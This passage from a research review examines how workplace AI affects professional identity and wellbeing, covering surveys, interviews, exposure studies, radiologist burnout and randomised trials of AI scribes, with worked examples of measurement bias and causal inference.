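The most detailed survey of the question is *The rise of artificial intelligence*, by Mirbabaie, Brünker and colleagues (2022). They screened 5,649 articles, found 24 possible predictors of identity threat and chose six that might apply to AI at work. They added a seventh, "AI identity", meaning how far people regard working with AI as an indispensable part of themselves. They then surveyed 303 employed people who had some experience of AI at work or in private life. Of these, 69% were in the United Kingdom.

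Three of the seven predictors were significant. People felt more threatened if they expected AI to lower their status or change their work, and less threatened if they had a stronger AI identity. Threats to job security and losses of skill, autonomy and control made no significant difference once the model included the other predictors. Together, the seven accounted for 56% of the variation in identity threat.

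Two items on the status scale are closer to skill and autonomy than to rank. One is "the introduction of AI will reduce my competences", and the other is about feeling limited in one's possibilities. The skill scale may therefore have failed only because it overlapped with the status scale. Two of the four skill items also asked about employees in general, not about the respondent. Given this wording, the results don't show that workers care more about their status than their skills.

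The items on changes to work are odd in a different way, because they measure whether AI gives a person more tasks and more responsibility, which an employer might present as a promotion. A journalist who used to write one article a day and now supervises six written by AI has more responsibility, but does less of what drew them to journalism.

More than half of the respondents (159 of 303) didn't use AI at their company, so many were describing what they expected to feel. Mirbabaie and colleagues found the same predictors among those who used it at work and those who didn't. Six managers with experience of introducing AI then endorsed all seven predictors in interviews, including the four that the survey had not supported. All six were men aged 24 to 38, and their opinions are not strong evidence of what threatens staff.

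Mirbabaie and colleagues measured identity threat by adapting a scale that Craig and colleagues had published in 2019 for information technology in general. Craig and colleagues define the threat as "the anticipation of harm to an individual's self-beliefs" from using a technology. The harm can be to a person's sense of worth, competence or authenticity. In the survey of 303 people, the adapted scale was internally consistent and distinct from the measures of the seven predictors, which makes it a reasonable choice for a study of AI. However, the survey didn't measure wellbeing, so it can't show whether a high score is associated with exhaustion or depression.

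Fang and colleagues found no comprehensive instrument that covers identity threat along with the demands, resources and control that AI brings to a job. Researchers who want to measure identity threat therefore have to add an identity scale to their questionnaire.

### From author to reviewer

The Danish company had encouraged its 1,200 staff to experiment with AI but had not required it. The engineers Alami and colleagues interviewed there generally accepted AI, and some used it for most of their coding, but they missed feeling that the work was their own. P12 said that "the final product feels like something I didn't make anymore". P2 would ask the AI for a solution, analyse it and decide that it seemed good, so he could vouch to some extent for something he hadn't built.

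Some of what they missed would never appear in a job description. P16 had worked hard to master keyboard shortcuts and to navigate a large codebase quickly. He had been proud of these skills, but now felt they were "not that important anymore".

Alami and colleagues use the term "agency displacement" for the extent to which AI takes over the activities in which people exercise judgment, expertise and ownership. They suggest this may matter more than how much a person uses AI. The table shows how many people in each role described a loss of craft identity or of meaning and satisfaction.

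| Role | People interviewed | Disrupted craft identity | Less meaning or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Software architects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Testers | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Senior managers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern fits the idea, because engineers write code, which AI now does, while testers judge other people's work, which AI can help with but had not taken over at this company. But the numbers are very small, and someone who mentioned a loss once counted the same as someone who talked about it at length.

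The interviewers also asked people how they felt about the change to their role and about being responsible for code they hadn't written. Such questions make people more likely to mention a loss. In the written survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues, 22 of 121 software professionals (about one in five) described having less ownership of their technical work or less control over it, compared with all ten engineers interviewed in Denmark. In the same survey, 24 were unsure which of their skills would keep their value. People write less in a text box than they say in a 50-minute interview, so the survey probably missed some cases, but it suggests that not every engineer feels this way.

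P17, an architect, is hard to place on either side because AI took away one way of using his expertise and gave him another. He called himself "just a prompt monkey" and said AI was taking away the fun parts of his job, such as checking his ideas in the code itself. But he also said, "I suddenly had a developer in my back pocket", because he could now build a prototype without waiting for anyone.

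Despite the zeros for testers, AI could still affect their professional standing. P1, a test manager, said that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". She avoided experimenting with more advanced AI tools at work because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for someone in her role. She worried about her status and about being dismissed, rather than about her craft.

### Lenders, doctors and designers

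Technology unsettled professions long before generative AI. Alami and colleagues cite Barley's classic study of how computed tomography (CT) scanning changed the work people did in radiology and who had expertise and status there. They also cite research on coal mining in the 1950s, when mechanisation broke up the roles by which miners had identified themselves and one another.

There is little evidence on how doctors feel about AI taking over the work that defines their profession. Selenko and colleagues cite a proposal that AI will require psychiatrists to manage data and work closely with software engineers, which could change what it means to be a competent psychiatrist. They also cite the idea that radiologists might come to see themselves as information specialists. Both are informed predictions rather than data on how many doctors feel diminished.

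Studies of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from what is said during an appointment, offer an indirect clue. In the studies that Fang and colleagues reviewed, burnout was generally lower after doctors began using these tools. Few people go into medicine to write notes, so if agency displacement is what harms workers, handing over this task should do little damage to doctors' professional identity. The lower burnout is at least compatible with that. AI that makes diagnoses would be a harder test of this idea.

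Guizani and colleagues describe interviews with 24 professionals in user experience, which concerns how people find and use a product's features. These professionals used generative AI mainly for writing rather than designing, so most still did the design work themselves. In another study, ten creative practitioners valued AI for helping them get past creative blocks, refine ideas and produce alternatives quickly.

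A designer who picks one of 20 AI sketches and reworks it may still feel like its author. A designer whose employer only wants them to approve a finished AI design is closer to the loan consultant. Both would answer "yes" if a survey asked whether they use AI at work, which is one reason such questions are a poor measure of identity.

### The fear of losing a skill

Some people also worry that they will lose their skills if they rely on AI. P7 wondered about losing access to the tools and asked, "will I still be good at it?" P1 feared that "skill atrophy" might eventually leave engineers unable even to review what the AI had written. A participant in the software survey worried about developers who can no longer say why their own code works.

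Workers can have this fear even if their skill isn't fading. An interpreter who now mostly checks machine output may be as good as ever, but has few chances to confirm it or to show clients. Alami and colleagues distinguish between having a competence and being able to express it in work that feels meaningful. Training can help workers gain or keep a competence, but it can do little to help them express it if their job no longer requires it.

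Several people at the Danish company had their own ways of keeping up their skills. P7 started each day by coding without AI because "if you don't use it, you lose it". P18 set aside time for the same purpose. P10, a test engineer, tried to solve problems herself before consulting the AI. These habits protect self-respect, and they are also practical, because someone who can no longer write good code will struggle to recognise bad code. But they take time, which an employer that expects faster output may be unwilling to give.

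People who are new to a profession may fear never acquiring the professional identity that experienced engineers may fear losing. P20, who had only two years' experience, limited his use of AI so that he wouldn't forget what he had learned. In the software survey, 21 of the 121 participants thought AI was disrupting how people enter or progress in the profession, and some worried that juniors would have too few routine tasks to learn the basics from.

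Loss of skill did not predict identity threat in Mirbabaie and colleagues' survey, which seems to contradict these accounts. The wording of the scales or the makeup of the sample could explain the difference. Respondents worked in consumer goods, education, healthcare and many other fields, and someone who doesn't regard a task as their craft has less reason to mind getting worse at it.

### Can people rebuild a professional identity?

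Many people adapt. Selenko and colleagues cite interview studies in which workers tended at first to see changes imposed by their employer as a threat. Some mourned the work they had lost, held on to their old identity or avoided the new tasks. Over time, they could accept the change if they adapted and revised their idea of their job. This was more likely if the change was gradual, they had a say in it, and they could safely learn and make mistakes before anyone judged them on the new work.

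Some people at the Danish company had begun to describe their profession differently. They saw themselves as directing the AI, guarding the overall design of the software, or solving customers' problems by whatever means. P19, a lead engineer, thought the human contribution was "seeing the missing parts in a solution or a setup". P10 said the job was about "delivering software, not delivering code".

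These examples are weaker evidence of repair than they look. P10 was a tester, and no tester in the study had described a disrupted craft identity, so she had little to repair. P19 had found a new way to describe his value but also said that losing the enjoyment of coding was "not a nice feeling". Redefining their value may restore people's sense of being useful without making their work more enjoyable. Some participants put up with the loss or looked for the enjoyment outside paid work.

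For others, AI improved the work. P10 said it helped her find gaps in her tests, and she liked working with it. Of the 121 software professionals in the survey, 29 saw AI as a career opportunity rather than a threat, while 24 doubted the future value of their expertise. P108, one of the 29, had no concerns about the future and said AI had made the work much easier.

Encouraging employees to embrace AI may not make them feel less threatened by it. Mirbabaie and colleagues found that people who embrace AI as part of who they are feel less threatened, but they surveyed people only once, and it is at least as likely that people embrace AI more readily when they don't feel threatened. Encouragement can also backfire. The Danish company used a five-level "AI maturity model" and hoped its staff would reach the upper levels. P1 found the measurement "very offensive and uncomfortable" and thought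 that fear was driving people to use AI.

### Does identity threat harm wellbeing?

The most direct evidence is a 2023 study by Gull and colleagues, which Fang and colleagues summarise. Workers who felt that AI threatened their identity saw their jobs as less secure, and this was linked to poorer wellbeing. The study didn't measure burnout.

Fang and colleagues propose that workers first see that AI might replace them, then feel that their identity is under threat, and then become emotionally exhausted. They list this as a proposition for future research to test. In Gull and colleagues' 2023 study, by contrast, identity threat comes before job insecurity.

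Identity threat could lead to fear of job loss, or the fear could come first. A loan consultant who no longer makes decisions may conclude that the bank will soon have no need for consultants. Another may hear that the bank plans to automate lending and begin to doubt that their expertise was ever worth much. If identity threat comes first, employers could also reduce people's fear for their jobs by leaving them some real decisions to make. If the fear comes first, a credible promise of employment could also protect their identity, though the Danish interviews suggest that it wouldn't be enough for people who miss the work itself.

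*A Moderated Mediation Model of AI-Driven Identity Threats and Employee Cyberloafing*, a 2026 preprint, looks at behaviour instead of wellbeing. It uses three waves of surveys with 507 employees to examine whether losing skill and autonomy threatens people's professional identity, and whether that threat leads to cyberloafing (using the internet for private purposes during working hours). Cyberloafing might be a way to escape tasks that no longer make a person feel competent, but it might also be a sign of boredom, and it is not a measure of distress.

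The Danish interviews suggest that at least some people find the change hard to bear. Asked how he dealt with the extra mental burden of working with AI, P7 said, "I don't. I just keep going." But Alami and colleagues didn't measure exhaustion or depression. P7 also had more code to check and more uncertainty about the tools, and either could wear him out regardless of how he felt about his profession.

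Exhaustion may be the wrong outcome to measure in some cases. An engineer whose AI does the interesting part of the job and leaves only easy approvals could sleep well and score as healthy on a burnout questionnaire that covers only fatigue, yet still find the work pointless. Studies of identity threat therefore need to measure meaning and satisfaction as well. They also need a separate measure of job insecurity, so that researchers don't mistake grief over losing the interesting work for fear of losing pay.

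## Do these stressors cause poor wellbeing or only accompany it?

Workers who feel threatened or overloaded by AI tend to report worse wellbeing, but most of the evidence comes from surveys that can't show which causes which. When researchers estimate people's exposure to AI from their occupation, the link with poor wellbeing is usually weak, and in several studies it disappears or reverses. Experiments show that stories about AI taking control can make people more anxious about being replaced, but they haven't shown that this anxiety leads to exhaustion.

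### Assistance, monitoring and threat

In the review cited above, Fang and colleagues searched for studies published up to 31 March 2026 and kept 43 of the 1,248 records they found. Only three of the 43, which include the 20 burnout studies mentioned earlier, used random assignment. The studies defined both AI and burnout too differently for the reviewers to average their results, so they looked for patterns instead. The clearest pattern concerned the role that AI played.

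| Role of AI | Typical studies of burnout | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive, such as drafting a doctor's notes | Trials and before-and-after studies in healthcare | Generally less burnout |
| Monitoring or control, such as assigning deliveries | One-time surveys of gig workers | More burnout |
| Perceived threat, such as expecting AI to replace one's job | Surveys of hotel staff, teachers and other employees | Mixed: more burnout, an indirect link or no link |

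The findings on perceived threat look mixed partly because the reviewers grouped fear of replacement with exposure to AI. The three surveys of AI awareness described earlier all linked it to more burnout or exhaustion, while the studies that found an indirect link or no link measured AI adoption or use.

An employer can't conclude from the table that a note-taking tool is safer than a monitoring system, because the studies differ in more than the role of AI. Eight of the ten studies of assistive AI took place entirely in healthcare, as did all three randomised ones. Both monitoring studies that measured burnout were one-time surveys of gig workers. Doctors and delivery riders differ in pay and job security, among other things, and a trial can support a causal claim that a one-time survey can't. Fang and colleagues found no study that compared AI monitoring with human supervision on a validated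 measure of burnout.

Reviews can also miss evidence. Sari and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of AI technostress, but excluded 304 of the 483 records they found because the papers were not freely accessible.

### Which came first?

Poor mental health may lead people to see more threats. This reverse causation would produce the same correlation as threats that damage mental health.

*Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a nationwide survey of doctors training in radiology, analysed burnout as a possible cause of fear about AI. Residents with symptoms of burnout had 1.89 times the odds of being concerned that AI would replace radiologists. Most studies in earlier sections treated fear as the cause and burnout as the effect, and these residents' answers are equally consistent with that explanation.

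An odds ratio is the same whichever of the two variables is treated as the outcome. The table below gives invented data for 200 residents, with an odds ratio close to the survey's.

| | Fears replacement | Doesn't fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 40 | 60 |
| No burnout | 26 | 74 |

The odds of fear are 40 to 60 among residents with burnout and 26 to 74 among the rest, an odds ratio of 1.9. The odds of burnout are 40 to 26 among fearful residents and 60 to 74 among the others, which gives the same ratio. Adjusting for age or workload would change both ratios a little, but it would not show whether the fear or the burnout came first.

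Studies that take the order of events into account can reach different conclusions from those that don't. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* (Bather, Cuevas and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies by Perlis and colleagues of the general US adult population. In one, people who used AI more had more symptoms of poor mental health. The other analysed survey data as if they came from a trial and found no effect of AI use on later depression. Neither study was about fear at work.

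A third factor, such as an employer's financial trouble, can also cause both the fear and the poor wellbeing. Following the same people over time doesn't always remove its influence.

### Questions that already contain distress

Some stressor scales partly measure the outcome that researchers want to predict. The overload items discussed earlier, for example, include complaints of not coping. Workers' answers to these items will correlate with their answers about exhaustion partly because both describe the same state.

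One such item can create a correlation from nothing. Suppose a workload scale has five items. Four measure only workload and correlate at 0.50 with one another. The fifth really measures exhaustion, so it correlates at 0.70 with a separate exhaustion scale and not at all with the other four. Suppose also that workload has no connection with exhaustion. The variance of the five-item total is then 11 (five for the items themselves and six for the correlations among the first four), and its correlation with exhaustion is

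*r* = 0.70 / √11 ≈ 0.21

That is larger than many of the coefficients in this field. Cronbach's alpha might not reveal the problem, since it is still about 0.68 here.

Researchers can reduce the overlap by asking for facts, such as how many AI drafts a person checked yesterday and how long it took. They can also remove the doubtful items and check whether the correlation remains. Neither step fully solves the problem. Factual questions, for example, leave out appraisal, which matters in the transactional theory.

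### One questionnaire, two scores

Even two scales with no overlapping items can correlate more strongly than the things they measure if the same people fill in both at one sitting. Someone in a bad mood may give gloomy answers to everything, and someone in a hurry may tick "agree" for every item. Researchers can estimate the effect of this shared-method bias if they make some assumptions.

Suppose a questionnaire measures fear of replacement and exhaustion. Each score depends on the trait of interest, the person's general way of answering and random error. A loading is the correlation between a score and one of these influences. If the true correlation between fear and exhaustion is 0.20, both trait loadings are 0.8 and both method loadings are 0.4, the researcher will observe

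*r* = (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.20) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.128 + 0.160 ≈ 0.29

More than half of the observed correlation comes from the way people answer. If fear and exhaustion had no connection at all, the researcher would still find a correlation of 0.16, which is statistically significant in a sample of 300. If the researcher measured fear and exhaustion with two methods that shared no bias, the observed correlation would be only 0.13, because random error weakens it.

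The usual correction for unreliable scales makes this inflation worse, because a person's answering habits are consistent from item to item and so count as reliability. Each scale here would have a reliability of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and dividing 0.288 by 0.80 gives a corrected correlation of 0.36, nearly twice the true one. The corrected figures in the meta-analysis by Liang and Wong, described earlier, may be too high for this reason. With the same loadings, a true correlation of −0.17 between fear and wellbeing would appear as the −0.27 they observed.

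These loadings are illustrative, and real ones vary. The bias can also hide a real link, because people who agree with everything will agree both that AI threatens their job and that they feel cheerful. In the example, this habit would turn a true correlation of −0.20 with cheerfulness into about +0.03. In the same example, when the true correlation is above about 0.44, random error lowers the measured correlation by more than the shared method raises it.

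Measuring fear one month and exhaustion the next removes the bias caused by a passing mood, but not by lasting habits in how people answer surveys. Sick leave records or a colleague's account would remove more of the bias, but a colleague may not know that someone is exhausted, and people take sick leave for many other reasons.

### Measuring exposure without asking about fear

Economists often avoid these problems by estimating workers' exposure to AI from their occupations, so all bookkeepers get the same score, whatever their mood. But the score is an estimate for the whole occupation and may be wrong for many workers in it.

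Koch and Lodefalk (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress*, used two surveys of German workers, from 2012 and 2018, with about 20,000 people in each. The second survey covered different people from the first. According to their 2024 working paper, each of 115 occupations received a score for how closely progress in AI matched the abilities it required. Workers reported whether their stress and work pressure had increased, stayed the same or decreased over the previous two years.

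Workers in occupations with higher AI scores were slightly less likely to report an increase. This remained true when Koch and Lodefalk compared people with similar pay and education in similar industries and workplaces. The share of all workers reporting an increase fell from 48% in 2012 to 42% in 2018.

AI may not be the reason workers in occupations with higher AI scores reported less stress. The link already existed in 2012, when very few German firms used AI, so the scores probably reflect other features of these occupations too. But the link was stronger in 2018, and it disappeared among workers whose employers had not introduced new software or machinery. Both findings would be expected if the technology reduced stress, although new software need not involve AI. Together, the scores for AI and robots explained almost none of the differences in workers' reported stress.

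The stress question also can't distinguish constant high stress from constant low stress. A nurse who had been under severe pressure for ten years would truthfully answer that her stress had stayed the same, as would someone whose job had always been easy.

Nazareno and Schiff's 2021 study used American survey data from 2002 to 2018. According to Georgia Tech, they scored 402 occupations for automation risk, based on a University of Oxford study, and considered how automation might affect workers through freedom, meaning, mental load, monitoring and job insecurity. Workers in occupations with higher risk scores reported less stress but poorer health. Routine jobs may be both less stressful and easier to automate, and their lower pay could explain some of the poorer health. The scores also don't measure whether any work had actually been automated.

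Another American study assigned automation risk partly by county. Safety+Health's *Fear of job loss to automation may harm worker health* reports that a 10% rise in a county's risk went with a fall of 2.38 percentage points in general health and 0.6 points in mental health. The study measured the risk of automation, not the fear of it that the headline mentions. Counties with many automatable jobs may also be poorer, which could harm the health even of people whose jobs are safe.

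### One German panel, two answers

The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same people for decades, so researchers can compare their wellbeing before and after AI spread. One team did this twice, using different definitions of exposure to AI, and reached different conclusions about job satisfaction and worry.

The earlier analysis, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2023), measured AI exposure using a 2020 survey question about how often people used systems that process language, images or information at work. It classed an occupation as highly exposed if its workers used such systems more than those in the median occupation. It assigned each person the exposure of the first occupation they had reported to the panel, so that later moves into or out of AI-related work could not distort the result. The sample had about 16,000 people aged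 25 to 65 who had started work before 2000.

The team then compared how the two groups changed after 2015, when German firms began to adopt AI more quickly. If satisfaction falls by 0.3 points among exposed workers and by 0.2 points among the rest, the estimated effect is −0.1 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant gap between the groups. It assumes that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. They had moved in parallel before 2015, which makes this assumption more believable.

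Compared with other workers, exposed workers became less satisfied with their lives by 0.04 standard deviations, about 13% of the difference associated with unemployment. They also became less satisfied with their jobs and more worried about losing them. But the team found no significant effect on general mental health, anxiety or diagnosed depression. More worry without measurable harm to mental health is hard to reconcile with the strong correlations in some surveys. The increase in worry may have been too small or too recent to do much damage.

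The later analysis, *AI and workers wellbeing* (Giuntella, Stella and König, 2025), measured exposure mainly by how much an occupation's tasks overlapped with the wording of AI patents. By this measure, exposed workers became no less satisfied with their lives or jobs and no more worried about job security. Their physical health improved slightly, their jobs became less physically demanding, and they worked about half an hour less a week. But among workers who said they used AI at least weekly, life and job satisfaction fell by about 0.05 standard deviations.

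Giuntella and colleagues suggest that workers' experience of AI matters as much as the tasks it automates. That may be right, but the two measures also pick out different people. A machine operator whose job resembles many AI patents might never use an AI system, while an office worker whose job resembles few of them might use one every day. Workers may also misreport their own use, since some don't know that their software contains AI.

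### Evidence from China, Europe and the United States

Two Chinese studies found better mental health where industry used more AI. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, matched a national household survey with city-level data on the spread of industrial AI, and concluded that changes in wages and work intensity explained part of the benefit. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* used a 2018 survey of factory workers and found the largest benefit among less-skilled workers. In that study, AI was associated with more overtime but also with a better working environment, which may have mattered more.

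These results are weak evidence about lawyers, because a machine that takes over heavy lifting relieves a different burden from a chatbot that drafts legal advice. The city data are also limited because they use one exposure figure for everyone in a city, whether they work in an automated factory or a barber's shop, and because cities that invest in AI may also have better jobs and hospitals.

*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a 2026 study of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, examined exposure to AI systems, automated tracking and algorithmic work allocation. More exposed employees had slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction. But a statistical model that included exposure explained almost none of the variation in how threatened employees felt. Exposure and felt threat therefore seem to be largely separate, so a study of one can't replace a study of the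 other.

Bather and colleagues analysed a March 2026 survey in which the US Census Bureau asked 6,238 employed adults which of 11 kinds of task they had used AI for at work. About 52% had used it for at least one. Moderate to severe psychological distress, measured by four questions on anxiety and depression, was about as common among these users (7.7%) as among other respondents (7.3%).

After adjustment for income, occupation, remote work and other differences, people who used AI for more tasks were more satisfied with their lives but more likely to be lonely. Loneliness was 13% more common for each standard deviation increase in AI use, which would raise the overall rate from 26% to about 30%. Using AI may make people lonelier because they ask it the quick questions they used to ask a colleague, or lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody to ask.

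The adjusted ratio for distress was 1.02, with a plausible range of 0.87 to 1.20. The survey is therefore good evidence against a large increase in distress, but a modest one remains possible. It also measured only how many kinds of task people used AI for, so a manager who asks a chatbot one question in each of six categories would score higher than a programmer who spends all day checking AI-written code.

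| Study | How researchers assigned exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and Lodefalk | AI score of the occupation | Slightly fewer reports of increased stress |
| Nazareno and Schiff | Automation risk of the occupation | Less stress, poorer health |
| Giuntella and colleagues, 2023 | AI use in the person's first recorded occupation | Lower satisfaction, more job worry, no clear effect on mental health |
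| Giuntella and colleagues, 2025 | Overlap between the occupation's tasks and AI patents | No loss of satisfaction, slightly better physical health |
| Yang and colleagues | Industrial AI in the person's city | Better mental health |
| *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* | AI systems, algorithms and tracking at work | Slightly lower wellbeing |
| Bather and colleagues | Number of task types for which the person used AI | No clear link with distress, more life satisfaction, more loneliness |

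### What an average can hide

A tiny average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people. Giuntella and colleagues cite figures showing that about 10% of German firms used AI in 2021. Suppose only one in ten workers in the exposed occupations encountered it. If those workers' life satisfaction fell by 0.40 standard deviations and nobody else's changed, the average for the occupations would fall by 0.04, which is what the team found. A drop of 0.40 would be larger than the drop associated with unemployment in the same data. A very small drop for everyone could equally produce the same average.

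The relationship between AI exposure and wellbeing can also be curved. Fang and colleagues describe a Chinese study by Wu and colleagues in which job satisfaction was highest at moderate exposure. A straight line fitted to such data can be almost flat, so a researcher who reported only that line would conclude that AI made no difference.

The effects may also change over time. Fang and colleagues propose that strain rises when an employer introduces AI, peaks while people adjust and falls as they master it. If so, a survey in the first month and another after two years could give different results even if both were accurate. The reviewers present this as a hypothesis because existing studies are too short to test the whole sequence.

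Different outcomes can also move in opposite directions. Koch and Lodefalk cite a survey of more than 10,000 Japanese workers in which people whose workplaces had AI were more satisfied but also more stressed, because their tasks had become more demanding and less routine. Averaging satisfaction and stress into a single wellbeing score would hide both changes.

Some of the people AI harms most may be missing from the data. The German survey with the stress question included only people with jobs, so it left out those who had lost theirs to automation or quit because of stress. The German panel analysis concentrated on middle-aged and older workers. Giuntella and colleagues add that strong job protection in Germany may have softened the effects. Their data end in 2020, so they can't show the effects of generative AI.

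### The Chinese radiologists

The largest study of AI use and burnout has a good sample but can't show the direction of the link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists across mainland China in 2023, nearly 90% of those they invited. They compared 3,017 who used AI regularly or consistently to interpret images with 3,709 who used it rarely or never. Radiologists counted as burnt out if they scored high for exhaustion or depersonalisation, a detached attitude to patients.

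The odds ratio for burnout, given earlier as 1.20, had a plausible range of 1.10 to 1.30. Among radiologists who didn't use AI, 38.6% had burnout after the researchers weighted the groups to make them comparable. Starting from that figure, the odds ratio converts to a percentage as follows:

odds without AI = 0.386 / 0.614 ≈ 0.63

odds with AI = 0.63 × 1.20 ≈ 0.75

share with AI = 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

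This suggests a difference of over four percentage points. However, the weighted burnout rate among radiologists who used AI was 40.9%, only 2.3 points higher than among the others. The discrepancy may arise because the model behind the odds ratio adjusted for further differences between individuals. About four in ten radiologists in each group had burnout, so most of it must have other causes.

Workload, the alternative explanation mentioned earlier, differed between the groups. Before the weighting, radiologists who used AI worked a median of 45 hours a week and read 131 images a day, compared with 40 hours and 100 images for the others. AI users were also more likely to work in the highest tier of hospital (79% against 44%). The weighting removed most of these differences, but the AI group still read slightly more images. The weighting also couldn't adjust for anything the survey didn't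 measure, such as how well each department's managers treated their staff.

Among radiologists, burnout rose with the frequency of AI use, with odds ratios of 1.17 for regular users and 1.39 for consistent users. Chance is unlikely to explain this gradient, but the gradient doesn't rule out reverse causation, since the most exhausted radiologists may rely on AI most. Liu and colleagues accept that burnout could lead people to adopt AI.

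The link between AI use and burnout was much stronger among radiologists who knew little about AI or disliked it. Consistent users in this group had 2.50 times the odds of burnout, compared with 1.30 times among radiologists who viewed AI more favourably. Having to use a tool they distrust may exhaust people, but people who are already exhausted may also become more distrustful of their tools.

A second Chinese study, of staff at 68 public hospitals, seems to conflict with the first. It found that radiologists who had used AI for longer tended to have less burnout, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a commentary on both studies. People may get used to the tools, which would fit the sequence that Fang and colleagues propose, or those who found AI exhausting may have stopped using it.

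### Experiments that make people afraid

An experiment can settle whether fear of AI or poor wellbeing came first, because the researchers create the fear themselves. If they randomly assign some people to read a worrying story about AI, those readers will differ from the comparison group in temperament or workload only by chance.

*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, a preprint, reports such an experiment with 314 people. Stories that emphasised AI's control over humans made people more anxious about being replaced. The effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. In a second study of 1,189 people, without random assignment, those who saw AI as taking control from humans were also more anxious about being replaced.

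People can therefore pick up this fear second-hand, without losing a job or seeing a colleague lose one. That helps to explain why exposure to AI at work poorly predicts how threatened people feel. A librarian whose employer has no AI may read alarming articles every morning, while a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm may never think about AI.

Yam and colleagues (2023) studied fear of robots by analysing data from 185 American metropolitan areas, running an experiment in Singapore and another online, and repeatedly surveying engineers in India as they worked. Exposure to robots increased job insecurity, even in industries that robots didn't threaten. The engineers who felt more insecure because of robots also had more burnout and were ruder to colleagues.

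The experiments are strong evidence that robots cause insecurity, but the evidence that insecurity leads to burnout comes from the engineers' own reports, which are open to the same doubts as any survey. Burnout could have made the engineers feel insecure, or a difficult project could have caused both.

A brief experiment could hardly test that second step. Burnout develops over months, and researchers could not ethically frighten people for that long. An experiment that uses a story to frighten people measures their answers a few minutes later, and the fear may fade within hours. Some participants may also guess the study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want.

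Small samples are another obstacle. Suppose a story raises fear by 0.30 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of fear lowers wellbeing by 0.20. The story would then lower wellbeing by

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 standard deviations

An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. With 314 people in total, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 or more. An experiment of that size could therefore show that a story frightens people but miss a real effect on their wellbeing.

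Researchers could learn more by reducing a fear that workers already have. In their online experiment, Yam and colleagues found that self-affirmation, in which people recall the values that matter to them, might buffer the harm from robot-related insecurity. An employer that had already decided to guarantee jobs during an AI rollout could announce the guarantee at randomly chosen sites a few months before the others. If fear and then exhaustion fell at those sites first, that would be much better evidence that the fear was causing the exhaustion.

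## When does AI reduce strain, and what protects workers?

The best evidence that AI can reduce strain comes from studies of AI scribes, software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinician's notes. In the strongest trial, a scribe lowered burnout scores by nearly a fifth. Confidence with AI, resilience and a supportive employer may protect workers, but the evidence for these comes mostly from surveys.

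AI scribes ease the heavy burden of record-keeping on doctors. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, cite a study in which doctors spent 49% of their office day on records and desk work and only 27% face to face with patients. The doctors then did another hour or two of record-keeping in the evening.

A clinician who uses an AI scribe asks for the patient's consent and records the visit, and the scribe drafts a note almost at once. With some scribes, the clinician can select a passage in the draft to see the transcript or hear the recording behind it. The scribe does most of the writing, but the clinician still has to check and edit the note before adding it to the patient's record.

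### A trial with a waiting list

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The team randomly assigned 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to get an AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13. Until week 13, the researchers could compare people who had the scribe with people still waiting for it, so an outside event such as a bad flu season would have affected both groups.

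The main measure of burnout combined exhaustion with detachment from work, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.49 at the start, and the scribe lowered it by 0.44 points (plausible range 0.25 to 0.62). The share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

Afshar and Baumann's slides give the standard deviation of the starting scores as 0.96, but this is probably a mistake. The three groups had standard deviations of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.56 and fairly similar averages, which together imply about 0.69, so someone may have swapped the digits. On that basis, the effect was

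0.44 / 0.69 ≈ 0.64 standard deviations

The average practitioner with a scribe would then be less burnt out than about 74% of those without one, which is a large effect for a tool that only helps with notes.

The scribe didn't clearly make work more fulfilling. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points, with a p-value of 0.04. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the scribe had no effect. The researchers had split the usual threshold of 0.05 between the two main outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025.

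The trial's strengths include a 99.7% survey completion rate and no funding from the scribe's maker. However, all participants had to be willing to use the scribe, and they knew whether they had it. Some may have felt worse because they were still waiting for it, which would exaggerate the benefit. The effect lasted throughout the trial, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), but from week 13 everyone had a scribe, so there was no comparison group.

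### Other randomised studies

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial that also had a group without scribes. The 238 physicians, from 14 specialties, either used one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or wrote notes as usual. On an exhaustion scale from 0 to 4, DAX users improved by 0.32 points more than the usual-care group, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.55. Nabla users improved by 0.23 points more, but the range just included zero. Exhaustion was a secondary outcome, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the result, but it is in the same direction as the Wisconsin result.

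The review by Fang and colleagues doesn't include this trial. It includes three randomised studies, and only the one in Wisconsin compared working with AI to working without it.

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave 160 volunteers two scribes, one after the other, in random order. Among the 136 whose surveys they analysed, work-related and personal burnout fell with both scribes, and the difference between the products was not meaningful. The random order makes the comparison between the scribes fair, but the study can't show that either one caused the fall, because nobody went without a scribe. A quieter season could also have reduced burnout.

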